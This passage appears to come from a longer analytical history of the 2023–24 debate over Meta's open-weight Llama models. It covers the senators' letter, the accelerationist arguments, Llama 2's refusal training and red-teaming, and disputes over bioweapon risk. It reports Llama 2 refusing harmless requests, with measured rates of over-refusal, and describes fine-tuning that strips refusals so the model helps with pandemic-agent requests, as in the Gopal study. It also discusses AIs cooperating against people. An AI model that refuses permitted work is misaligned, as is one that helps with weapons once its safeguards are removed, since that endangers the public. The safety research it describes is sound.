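Supporters of open models took the letter as a threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told VentureBeat that it was a "nasty gram" with an unspoken "or else". He expected lawmakers to put similar pressure on the companies that host open models, thereby regulating open source without passing a law. The letter proposed no rule and could not compel Meta to reply, but Thierer's point was that a company may give in anyway. Meta had the money and lawyers to ignore two senators and did not give in, but a small hosting company might.

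Others suspected OpenAI of being involved in the letter. William Falcon, who runs the start-up Lightning AI, said it almost felt as if OpenAI and Congress were working together. Steven Weber, a professor at Berkeley, thought that Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, was "running scared" of free competition, as it had been of Linux in the 1990s. Neither offered evidence of coordination, though the letter did repeatedly use OpenAI as the standard for how a responsible company behaves. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), also connected the letter to the May hearing where Altman had testified. But Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of OpenAI, testified at that hearing too, and the two senators could have worried about a widely reported leak without Altman prompting them.

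Vipul Ved Prakash, co-founder of Together, which was building an open copy of LLaMA's training data, disputed the substance of the letter. He had helped to create a widely used spam filter, and he said spammers would not use language models because they had much cheaper methods. His argument, like Narayanan and Kapoor's similar one, does not cover personal pleas for money, which were the senators' example. Prakash also compared LLaMA to programming languages, which society doesn't restrict although people write malware in them. The comparison is weak because a programming language does not write the malware for its user.

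Christopher Manning, director of the Stanford AI Lab, wanted regulations and norms for large models and accepted that people could use LLaMA for spam or disinformation. But he did not consider the release "an unacceptable risk", since LLaMA was less capable than the best closed models and not dramatically larger than earlier open ones. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion weights and EleutherAI's biggest open model had 20 billion. LLaMA's advantage over earlier open models was somewhat greater than its size suggests, because Meta had trained it on so much text.

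Manning and William Falcon also pointed out that a government-backed institute in the United Arab Emirates had just released an even better open model, also called Falcon. Manning concluded that LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of language models. That was plausible by June but is less convincing for March, when the leak gave the public something it could not yet get elsewhere.

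### Andreessen's case against regulation

Andreessen's essay contained the fullest accelerationist answer to the kind of oversight the senators wanted, though it was not a reply to them and he did not mention them. He explained in an interview, which Shin (2023) covered in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington and Brussels.

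In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) borrowed an idea that economists had drawn from Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. Baptists campaigned for the ban because they believed alcohol was destroying society, while bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained because the ban removed their legal competitors. Andreessen compared the Baptists to people who sincerely fear disaster from AI, and the bootleggers to chief executives who would make more money if governments approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open source. He thought the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example was the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformers wanted as a check on banks that were "too big to fail", but after which those banks grew much larger.

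Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Andreessen proposed letting big companies and start-ups build as fast as they could, without government protection, and allowing open-source AI to "freely proliferate" with no regulatory barriers. Even if free models never beat the paid ones, he wrote, students could learn from them and people could have AI regardless of how much money they had. He also made this case to the Senate in a written statement.

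He admitted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he argued that restricting the technology couldn't prevent this, because AI is "math and code" rather than a rare material like plutonium. He said only a world government that monitored every computer could stop it. This is a good argument about models that are already public, but a new model starts out on its developer's machines. The API the senators suggested would only have required Meta to keep its model there, which doesn't take anything like a world government.

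Andreessen preferred to punish misuse and to use AI for defence. He wrote that he did not know of a single proposed bad use of AI that wasn't already illegal. The fake pornography in the senators' letter does not fit that claim well. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*, Senator Amy Klobuchar said at the July hearing that only about half of the states gave people control over the use of their name, image and voice, and that victims of fake recordings elsewhere had little recourse. Andreessen's answer would be to ban each new abuse as people identify it, but a ban would come too late for the first victims, and prosecutors can do little about a swindler they can't find.

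His argument about capture is stronger, and it applies to open models in a way he did not spell out. Suppose a licence costs $5 million in testing and legal fees. OpenAI could easily pay, but a university group would give up. Other rules would exclude open models however much their developers could spend. At the July hearing, Russell proposed that companies should have to recall systems that break certain rules, and Amodei agreed that regulators needed a way to recall or modify a model that proved unsafe. Anthropic can comply by switching off its service, but the developer of an open-weight model has no way to comply. A general duty of recall would therefore amount to a ban on open release, and companies like Anthropic would gain. That is a reason to examine such a rule closely, though a model might still be dangerous enough to justify it.

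Andreessen applied his suspicion of motives unevenly. He described AI safety experts as people "paid to be doomers" and linked to a Stanford report as one example of critics on a payroll. The writer Alan Jacobs, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that the report's researchers already worked at Stanford and had found many benefits as well as risks. Jacobs added that Andreessen would grow richer if AI succeeded. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, which save money when they can build on free models. He had also sat on Meta's board since 2008. Neither his interests nor Altman's show that their arguments are wrong.

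The firm also overstated the safety case for openness. Critics of open models often call AI a "black box", meaning that researchers can't fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. In 2023 the firm told the US president, and later the UK Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved this issue" and so ensured the integrity of open models. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, reports that Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's research on the inner workings of models, publicly contradicted the claim. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later conceded that it was false.

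### Where the letter and the essay conflict

The senators and their critics disagreed less about competition than the angry reaction suggested. The senators had already written that they did not want "a few select corporations" to dominate AI, and the company they were criticising was itself a giant. At the July hearing, Blumenthal said that agencies often become captive to the industries they regulate, and he wanted to give people the right to sue AI companies directly as a check on that. This remedy would not have satisfied Andreessen, since the fear of lawsuits could discourage a small open-source project more than a large company. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman said he opposed regulatory capture while recommending licences for AI systems above a certain capability.

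The two sides disagreed mainly about what a company owes the public before it releases a model. The senators expected Meta to assess the danger first, publish its findings and consider safer ways of giving access. Andreessen thought the state should act against people who misuse a model and leave its release alone. If he meant "whatsoever" literally, no open model could be too dangerous to publish, however capable. The senators asked Meta how it would decide that a model was too dangerous to release, but they did not suggest a threshold themselves.

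## The open release of Llama 2 and the protest against it

When Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, it stopped screening applicants, published the weights on purpose and allowed companies to build products with them. It also released Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot with the refusal training that the first Llama had lacked. Ten weeks later, campaigners gathered outside Meta's San Francisco office to demand that it stop publishing model weights.

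### What Meta released

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, each available as a base model and as a chatbot. Meta also trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back for lack of time to red-team it properly, which means having people attack the model in search of harmful behaviour.

Llama 2 beat the other open models Meta tested, but it was not a frontier model. The largest version scored 68.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, just below the 70 per cent of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and far below GPT-4's 86.4. It was weaker at programming, solving 29.9 per cent of one set of problems, compared with 67 per cent for GPT-4.

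Touvron and colleagues argued that outsiders would help find the models' faults and that small businesses could use technology they could not afford to build. Nobody else would have to repeat the training, which took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or about 380 years on a single chip. Safety advocates worried that people with bad intentions could skip that work too.

The new licence allowed commercial use to encourage collaboration and new applications, according to *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024). The exception for companies with more than 700 million monthly users affected only a handful of Meta's largest rivals. Another clause forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve language models outside the Llama family.

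Users also had to follow an acceptable use policy, which Touvron and colleagues summarise as a ban on uses that break laws, regulations or other applicable rules. The policy was more specific, forbidding military work, fraud, spam and disinformation, among other uses.

### How Meta trained the chatbot to refuse

Meta's staff and contractors first wrote prompts they thought would provoke a harmful answer, and paired each with the answer the model should give. They fine-tuned the model on a few thousand of these examples. They then switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare several of a model's answers to the same prompt and pick the best. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and scores each new answer. Further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

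Meta used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, because the two aims conflicted. An answer explaining how the organisers of a Ponzi scheme set it up scored 0.98 for helpfulness but 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that didn't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety.

The last technique was context distillation. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a dangerous prompt and recorded the answer. It then trained the model to give that answer without the instruction. The instruction sometimes made a good answer vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the answer given without the instruction.

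Touvron and colleagues illustrate the effect with a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. An early version of the chatbot wrote a plea from a traveller who had lost everything in a robbery, while the final version refused and explained why. The senators' letter had described LLaMA complying with a similar request.

More than 350 people took part in the red-teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights. Meta measured the number of prompts each person found per hour that made the model break its rules. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The teams also tested whether the models could help someone make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. In its paper, Meta described those findings only as "marginal" and said it had dealt with them. Outsiders therefore had little information for judging a critic's claim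 later that year that Llama 2 could explain how to make anthrax.

For the final comparison, Meta put about 2,000 hostile prompts to its own models and several others. Three people rated each answer, and the majority decided whether it broke the rules. Llama 2-Chat did as well as ChatGPT or better. Falcon, the Emirati model, broke the rules about as often as Meta's withheld 34-billion-parameter version (3.88 and 4.45 per cent), but many of its answers were only a sentence or two long and not very helpful. Meta had written both the prompts and the rules, and Touvron and colleagues warn that the rules probably favoured its own models. The red-teamers had also examined only English output.

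This was far more than Meta had published about the first Llama, and it answered much of the senators' complaint about missing risk assessment. But Meta had tested the chatbot as released. Such tests are more useful for a closed model, because its users cannot change it. With Llama 2, a malicious user could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, or start from a base model that had none. Meta's results are good evidence that the chatbot would seldom shock an ordinary customer, but they are not much help in judging what a determined criminal could do with the weights.

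### Refusals of harmless requests

Many users complained that Llama 2-Chat refused too much. Meta had anticipated the problem when it tested different amounts of safety training. One test prompt asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With a tenth of the safety examples, the model supplied an insult and a reminder to be kind; with a quarter, it objected before telling some jokes; and with half, it only lectured. Words such as "bomb" could also trigger a refusal regardless of the request, and with more safety training the model's responses became more cautious about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

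Touvron and colleagues admit that in some instances "our safety tuning goes too far". They put the rate of false refusals at about 0.05 per cent on ordinary prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had designed to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

*XSTest* (2023) measured the problem independently with 250 safe prompts of this kind. Llama 2 declined to say how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, even though it identified the question as being about a game. The table shows the share of safe prompts each model refused.

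| Model | Refused fully | Refused partly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38% | 21.6% |
| Mistral, with a cautious standing instruction | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |
| Mistral, without the instruction | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The figures of 38 per cent and 0.05 per cent are compatible because *XSTest* consists entirely of prompts likely to confuse a model. An office worker drafting letters would have met few refusals, but a crime novelist or a programmer asking how to "kill" a process would have met many. The comparison with GPT-4 is more damaging to Meta, because GPT-4 also had refusal training, yet its false refusals fell almost entirely in one category, questions about the private details of fictional characters. Mistral's low score means less, since a model that refused nothing would score perfectly on safe prompts.

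People who wanted models without restrictions treated such refusals as proof that safety training imposed a company's manners on everyone else. Eric Hartford, a programmer who released "uncensored" chatbots, had argued that spring that software on his own computer should do what he told it to, and that refusals reflected the values of one culture. These are reasonable complaints about a chatbot that will not tell a joke at someone's expense. Open weights also had the benefit of letting users who disliked Meta's settings change them without waiting for Meta. But removing all the refusals to get the jokes also produces a model that will write scam emails. The evidence on over-refusal supports making refusals more accurate, but has little bearing on whether a model should help with crime.

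Later models became better at telling safe requests from harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a small Llama 3.1 chatbot answered 85 per cent of the safe prompts in *XSTest* and only 7 per cent of the requests in a standard harmful set. *Refuse without Refusal* also traces part of the problem to the wording of the training examples. When the examples explained why a request was harmful but left out the stock refusal at the start, Llama 3.1 answered 81 per cent of the safe prompts, compared with 52 per cent when the examples included both. It also answered 6 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 4 per cent.

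### The protest on 29 September

The protesters wanted Meta to stop publishing weights altogether. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, announced the demonstration ten days ahead. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) demanded that Meta stop the "irreversible proliferation" of weights, take the risks of AI seriously and take responsibility for the harm its models caused. The protesters met at 4 p.m. on a Friday outside Meta's building on Howard Street.

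The slogan is correct that nobody can recall published weights. Its use of "proliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, also implies that the weights are dangerous enough for this to matter. Elmore's case depended on that implication and on Meta's stated plan to keep releasing better models.

She developed the argument in a press statement published in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). She wanted governments to regulate AI the way they regulate medicines and aeroplanes, requiring developers to show it was safe before releasing it. She took Yann LeCun to believe that good people's AI would defeat bad people's, and rejected this as a Wild West in which "my good AI fights your bad AI". She pointed out that Meta had released a base version of Llama 2 with no safety training, and that researchers had found that language models could help with phishing, cyberattacks, dangerous chemicals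 and biological attacks.

Peter Park, an MIT researcher who also ran the campaign group StakeOut.AI, told insideHPC that people were already misusing openly released models for nonconsensual pornography, hateful content and graphic violence. He expected Llama 2 and its successors to make fraud and propaganda much easier. The pornography is well documented, but it came from image generators, as did the pornography cited in the senators' letter. The statement's list of dangers also concerns language models in general, and the statement includes no estimate of how much Llama 2 added to what criminals could get from ChatGPT or a search engine.

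Reporters presented the protesters' views alongside the case for openness. beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta’s “Irreversible Proliferation” of AI* carried a report from the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which quoted the slogan and then the opposing view that people can trust AI only if its developers work in the open. DailyAI added that free models threatened the businesses of Microsoft and OpenAI. Elmore was pleased with the coverage, since the event had cost only about $2,000 apart from her salary. Meta did not change its policy, and it released Llama 3 in April 2024.

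### Objections from other safety advocates

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared Elmore's fear of advanced AI. Her announcement had opened by calling Meta's models "fundamentally unsafe". One critic replied that the existing models were far less dangerous than the systems most safety researchers worried about, and that Llama had probably done more good than harm so far. He advised her to protest against Meta's policy of releasing future models, because he feared that safety advocates would otherwise have a record of false alarms when the important debates came in five or ten years.

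Elmore answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later models would be worse. Others defended her on tactical grounds. A former animal-welfare campaigner said that vague slogans had often helped win specific reforms, since most of the public would remember only that a company was doing something bad. Another supporter thought climate protesters had exaggerated without discrediting climate scientists.

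The critic had the stronger case on the facts. The claim that Llama 2 was unsafe could be checked, and on the evidence available in September 2023 it was hard to defend in the sense most safety researchers meant. A claim about future models was easier to defend but harder to convey at a protest. Elmore found it difficult to get the message about weights across and decided to focus her next protests on a general pause.

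Elmore changed her statements in response to two of the objections. She had written that anyone could remove the models' safety measures. A reader pointed out that Meta also published base models, which had none to remove. Elmore had not known this, and the press statement made the point explicitly. Her announcement had also accused Meta of exploiting the open-source movement's goodwill while using a licence that was not really open source. Critics noticed that this blamed Meta for not being open enough, the reverse of her main complaint, and she removed the accusation.

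Other safety advocates doubted that the release was harmful. Researchers outside the big companies needed capable models to experiment on. Free models might also reduce the income of the frontier laboratories, which some of these advocates feared more than Meta. But outside programmers might find faster ways to train and run models, which would speed up the whole field. Nobody in the discussion could quantify these effects.

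### LeCun and the Mozilla statement

In late October 2023, LeCun wrote on Twitter that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were lobbying to capture the regulation of AI, and he accused scientists who warned of catastrophe of helping them. He argued that if the lobbying succeeded, a few companies would control the systems through which people get most of their information, which he considered the real catastrophe.

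The charge did not answer the protest, whatever its merits against the laboratories, because Elmore was selling nothing and wanted OpenAI and Google to stop as well. LeCun also gave too little support for his confidence that good AI would defeat bad AI. That outcome is plausible for spam, where a mail company can run a filter that a spammer can't evade, but less so where one attack can do lasting damage before anyone responds.

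Mozilla published its "Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness" on 31 October, the day before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. LeCun signed it. The signatories accepted that malicious people could abuse open models and that careless developers could misapply them, but said the same was true of closed models and that public access and scrutiny had tended to make technology safer. They called it naive and possibly dangerous to believe that only tight corporate control could prevent large-scale harm. Like Andreessen in his June essay, they also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

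The signatories and Elmore disagreed about what past experience shows. When a researcher finds a flaw in open software such as the Firefox browser, the developers fix it and most users soon get the update. With an open-weight model, anyone who wants the flawed version can keep it, so scrutiny helps protect honest users but does little to stop people who want to do harm. The statement called for a range of approaches, from open source to open science, and did not commit its signatories to publishing the weights of every future model, so a signatory could still think a particular model was too dangerous to release.

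### Hotz against Yudkowsky and Leahy

George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, defended open AI in two public debates in the summer of 2023. On 15 August he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes on YouTube, though they hardly discussed publishing weights. Hotz's case for openness depends on his expectation that many powerful AIs would compete, so that none could dominate, but Yudkowsky argued that they would cooperate with one another against people.

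In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz, posting as geohot (2023), was glad that he and Yudkowsky had found an "empirical point of disagreement", which was whether superintelligent AIs could solve the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this dilemma, two AIs each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each AI scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

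Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had found a way for some simple programs that can read each other's code to cooperate. Each program cooperates only if it can find a proof that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, keeps them from waiting for each other forever. It holds that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself. If the statement that both programs cooperate has a proof, both will find the proof and cooperate, so the theorem applies and they do cooperate.

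Hotz was 99 per cent sure that this would not work for real AIs. He expected them to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" about which nobody could prove such things, and he said that his source code was the last thing he would give someone he was negotiating with. These are good reasons to doubt this method, but AIs could still cooperate without it, because those that deal with each other repeatedly, as companies and countries do, have ordinary reasons to keep their promises. Yudkowsky also thought that AIs clever enough to see the benefit would look for other methods, though neither man could test his prediction.

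They also disagreed about how fast AI would advance. geohot estimated the computing power of all the world's machines at 2 zettaflops (a zettaflop is a billion trillion calculations a second) and that of all human brains at 160,000 zettaflops. Machines would have to double their power about 16 times to catch up, which would take more than 60 years at his rate of one doubling every four years. The estimate counts only raw computing power, not improvements in software. Yudkowsky said his argument depended only on the gap between AIs and people eventually becoming large enough, not on a sudden leap.

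Yudkowsky and Hotz disagreed about what to do because their values differed. Yudkowsky wanted international control of AI chips. Both men agreed that such an authority sounded terrifying, but Yudkowsky would accept it to prevent extinction. On whether AIs might eventually turn against humanity, Hotz said that this would happen slowly and was a problem for future generations.

Hotz had spoken much more directly about open release in the other debate, with Connor Leahy, who ran the AI safety start-up Conjecture and had earlier helped to found EleutherAI. Hotz told him that he was not afraid of superintelligence, only of a small group having one when he did not. He compared such a group to a farmer, whose intelligence gives him complete power over his chickens. He proposed open-source AI as the remedy, saying that with an AI of his own at home, he could defend himself against manipulation by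 companies and governments.

Leahy shared the fear of concentrated power but thought Hotz had overlooked that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence serve its owner. He expected that handing out copies would therefore produce many systems that ignored people altogether. He also claimed that more than a hundred organisations already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they got the right software. If he was right, publishing that software would be the decisive step.

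Hotz's replies made his own plan look weaker. He said that no technical method would make an AI care about people, and that he would treat his AI as an equal and hope for the best. But an AI he cannot rely on would protect him poorly. He also feared that one organisation might acquire more than half the world's computing power. Free weights do not prevent that, because Meta could give everyone a copy of Llama and still own far more chips than its users.

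Hotz and Leahy were frank about their values. Hotz thought that only an "unbelievable degree of tyranny" could stop everyone from building dangerous AI, and he said he would rather die than live under it. Leahy wanted his friends to be alive in 20 or 50 years and thought it was reasonable to ask for a few years' delay. New evidence about alignment might have changed Hotz's predictions, but it would not have made him accept that kind of control.

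### Verdon against Leahy

Leahy debated Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder known as Beff Jezos, for three hours in February 2024. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), Verdon stressed growth, adaptability and the danger of centralised control, while Leahy pressed him on markets and the need for regulation. They began with whether governments should ban any technology, using leaded petrol as an example. The example is awkward for an accelerationist because companies sold leaded petrol for decades although it poisoned people, and it took government bans to end its use in cars.

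The difference in values was about what growth is for. The programme spent 13 minutes on growth versus other things people value, and later covered the is-ought gap, the point that describing how the world works does not settle what anyone should do. Someone like Leahy, who cares first about particular people surviving, could accept all of e/acc's claims about physics and still want to slow down.

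The factual dispute closest to Llama came up in a discussion on Machine Learning Street Talk about open-source designs for the F-16 fighter jet, and then about whether technology favours attackers or defenders. The jet is an easier case for openness than a language model, because someone with the plans for an F-16 still needs a factory, an engine and a pilot, while the weights of Llama 2 are already a working product. Whether openness helps the defender also depends on the kind of attack. Programmers can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and longer to distribute.

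## The dispute over Llama 2 and biological weapons

On 13 September 2023, eight weeks after Meta released Llama 2, Tristan Harris told a closed meeting at the US Senate that his engineers had used the model to get instructions for making a biological weapon. Mark Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find such instructions on the internet. If so, Llama 2 had added little to the danger. Neither man published anything that would let outsiders check these claims.

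### The forum and Zuckerberg's opening remarks

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had invited more than 20 executives, civil rights leaders and consumer advocates to advise Congress on AI. Each speaker had three minutes, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours behind closed doors* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer kept reporters out, and senators could not ask questions in the morning session. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) quoted Josh Hawley, who had co-written the June letter to Meta, calling the meeting "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age". Because the meeting was closed, most of the evidence about the exchange comes from people who spoke anonymously.

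In his opening statement, which Meta published as *Mark Zuckerberg’s Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) named safety and access as the two defining issues for AI. On open release, he said "we're not zealots about this", adding that Meta did not open source everything and thought closed models were good too. He gave four reasons for openness at the current stage. First, he wanted American companies to set the standard the world used, and warned that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. Second, he said Meta could build safeguards into its models. Third, he said outsiders could find flaws in open software and share the fixes. Fourth, he said open models gave people and businesses access to tools they would not otherwise have.

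Harris attacked the argument about safeguards. Zuckerberg described choosing the training data, red-teaming, fine-tuning, and working with cloud companies to add filters to the systems that "most people will actually use". Those filters do not affect someone who runs the model at home, which was the case Harris had in mind.

Zuckerberg said, as he had in June, that Meta would reconsider if its systems ever got close to superintelligence. But a model with less expertise than a good virologist could still help a novice through a dangerous project.

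### What people said happened

According to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald, Harris told the room that his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, and that the model then answered prompts with instructions for developing a biological weapon. Two people familiar with the meeting told the Post about Zuckerberg's retort about the internet.

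Two senators who were present and another person familiar with the forum gave other reporters a slightly different version, in which Harris's engineers took Llama 2 for a "test drive" and, after some prompting, got a detailed guide to making anthrax. The published account does not mention any alteration to the model. Zuckerberg said people could find such a guide on YouTube. Harris answered that they could not, and that no video would match the detail and guidance the model gave.

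These versions are compatible, since the engineers could have removed the controls and then prompted the altered model. But the versions support different criticisms of Meta. If persistent questioning was enough, Meta's refusal training had failed. If the engineers had to remove the controls first, they showed that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. The Post's version is more specific, and the sum is plausible, because other people removed Llama 2's refusals for less.

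Accounts also differ on who came out better. One senator remembered the exchange as among the few moments that made people take notice. Benzinga's *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees*, a later article based on a Politico report, described it as a victory for Zuckerberg, saying he found the same information with a Google search while the room burst out laughing. It quoted an unnamed official as saying that Harris's claim "wasn't the slam dunk" he had expected. Benzinga's account is the weakest of the three because it is secondhand and was produced partly with an AI tool. Still, the senator was also anonymous, and people in the same room can notice different things. Harris and his colleague Aza Raskin recalled the exchange five days after it took place in a podcast, the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington*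 (2023).

Nobody at the forum pressed either man before the meeting moved on to the next speaker, and the reaction there would not have shown who was right anyway. Harris had a good reason not to publish the instructions, but he offered no specialist's assessment of them. A language model can write a convincing guide with errors that only a specialist would notice.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic had told the Senate in July that certain steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI tools of the time could supply some of it only "incompletely and unreliably". He expected that to change within two or three years. His testimony contradicted Zuckerberg's claim that everything was online. But Llama 2 was weaker than the best closed models, so it is unlikely to have given Harris's engineers a complete and accurate guide.

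### Measuring marginal risk

Harris and Zuckerberg were arguing about marginal risk, the harm a model adds, though neither used the term. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) compares open models with closed ones and with older technology such as web search. It sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk, which the table applies to this dispute.

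| Step | What an analyst would ask about Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who is the attacker, what training and money do they have, and what would the model do for them? |
| Existing risk | How likely is an attack by such a person if no open model exists? |
| Existing defences | What already stands in the way, such as controls on buying materials? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much does Llama 2 add to a search engine or a closed chatbot? |
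| Ease of defence | Could society cheaply offset whatever it adds? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What does the analysis take for granted, for instance about later models? |

Harris identified a threat and gave an alarming demonstration, but he offered no evidence about what his engineers could have found without Llama 2. Zuckerberg simply asserted that the model added nothing to what they could have found elsewhere.

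The 25 authors included people with a stake in openness, such as Joelle Pineau of Meta and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. But their framework does not always favour open models. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to fake sexual images of real people, they found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low. On biological weapons, they cited studies by the think tank RAND and by OpenAI, which found that language models did not give significantly better access to the necessary information than the internet did. They added that information might not be the main obstacle.

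They also acknowledge that the framework cannot determine whether a model should be released. It does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only dangers people have already thought of.

### What a fair test would measure

To test whether Llama 2 helps an untrained attacker more than a search engine does, researchers could recruit several hundred people with no laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups would have ordinary internet access, and one would also have Llama 2 with its refusals removed, since an attacker would remove them. Both would have the same time and equipment to work on a harmless task that needed skills similar to an attacker's. Judges who did not know who had used the model would record how many people in each group succeeded, how long they took and where the others got stuck.

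A third group using a closed chatbot such as ChatGPT would show whether people could get the same help by asking it innocent-sounding questions. If they could, publishing Llama 2's weights would have added little, even if both models were much better than Google.

The test would need to cover laboratory work as well as written answers. In an invented example, an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of making a sound plan, then a 20 per cent chance of getting the materials, and then a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in the laboratory. The overall chance of success is 0.5 per cent. If a model raises only the first figure, to 90 per cent, the overall chance rises to 0.9 per cent. Both sides could cite this result. Accelerationists could point out that an attacker would still fail more than 99 times in 100, and safety advocates that 1,000 attempts would produce, on average, nine successes instead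 of five.

Small differences like that are hard to detect. If 5 per cent of the internet group succeeded and the model doubled the rate to 10 per cent, researchers would need roughly 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with a conventional two-sided test.

Open-weight models could still matter a great deal, because a pandemic can kill so many people. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates that models of a certain capability would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. Such a pandemic would kill about 30 million people, so the increase averages out to more than 30,000 deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on how many fairly competent people want to cause a pandemic.

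### The Gopal study

A month after the forum, a group mostly from MIT and SecureBio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, published an experiment with an altered Llama 2. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain the 1918 pandemic flu virus. The organisers chose this virus because most people have some immunity to its descendants, which makes a new pandemic from it unlikely.

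Each participant questioned two versions of the largest Llama 2 model. "Base" was Meta's chatbot. "Spicy" was a version that a programmer had fine-tuned to answer everything and that the researchers had trained further on virology papers, though this made no noticeable difference to its ability. Participants had to state their evil intentions openly. Gopal and colleagues reasoned that Llama 2 would refuse such blunt requests almost as reliably as a future model with excellent safeguards would refuse subtler ones, so the experiment could show what happens when someone removes good safeguards.

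Eleven of the 17 followed this instruction closely. Meta's chatbot almost always refused them, while the altered one nearly always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. The researchers compared the conversations with a private checklist of the information someone would need. Nobody obtained all of it in the one to three hours they had, though one person came close. False citations and other errors from the models wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers were able to get the missing information from the altered model themselves, but they already knew what to ask and which answers to ignore.

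The experiment is good evidence that people who have a model's weights can remove its refusals. It is much weaker evidence on whether Llama 2 made an attack easier, because the study had no comparison group that used only the internet. Participants could also search the web, so it is impossible to tell how much of their progress came from the models. Kapoor and colleagues scored the study against their six steps and found that it clearly identified the threat and partly covered existing defences, but did not address the other four steps.

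Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism, writing that they did not claim the model gave out information people could not get elsewhere. They argued that a language model saves people from searching many pages, explains difficult material and helps them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. That is a reasonable account of why people use chatbots, but including a group with only internet access would have tested the claim directly.

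One author, writing in a personal capacity, later also conceded that a comparison group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author accepted that the study did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but still thought that better models would, by acting as cheap tutors and answering the practical questions that a new student asks a senior colleague in the laboratory.

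A critic replied that closed models already answered such questions because most sound innocent. This is a strong objection to blaming open weights in particular, since a closed developer's monitoring will miss a careful user who asks only what any biology student might ask.

Gopal and colleagues also made a forecast that one experiment with a 2023 model could not support. They wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold at which open release does more harm than good, but stated without qualification that future models would. They proposed making developers who release weights, or fail to protect them, liable for any catastrophe that results, whoever causes it. Developers would have to buy insurance, as nuclear power companies do, with premiums that rose with a model's biological abilities. The critic called this a ban under another name. In theory a harmless model would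 cost nothing to insure, but an insurer who can't measure the added risk will probably charge heavily for the uncertainty.

### Trials with a comparison group

Two studies published in February 2026 made the comparison that Gopal and colleagues had left out. Both mainly used leading closed models from 2025, which were much more capable than Llama 2, and neither tested Llama.

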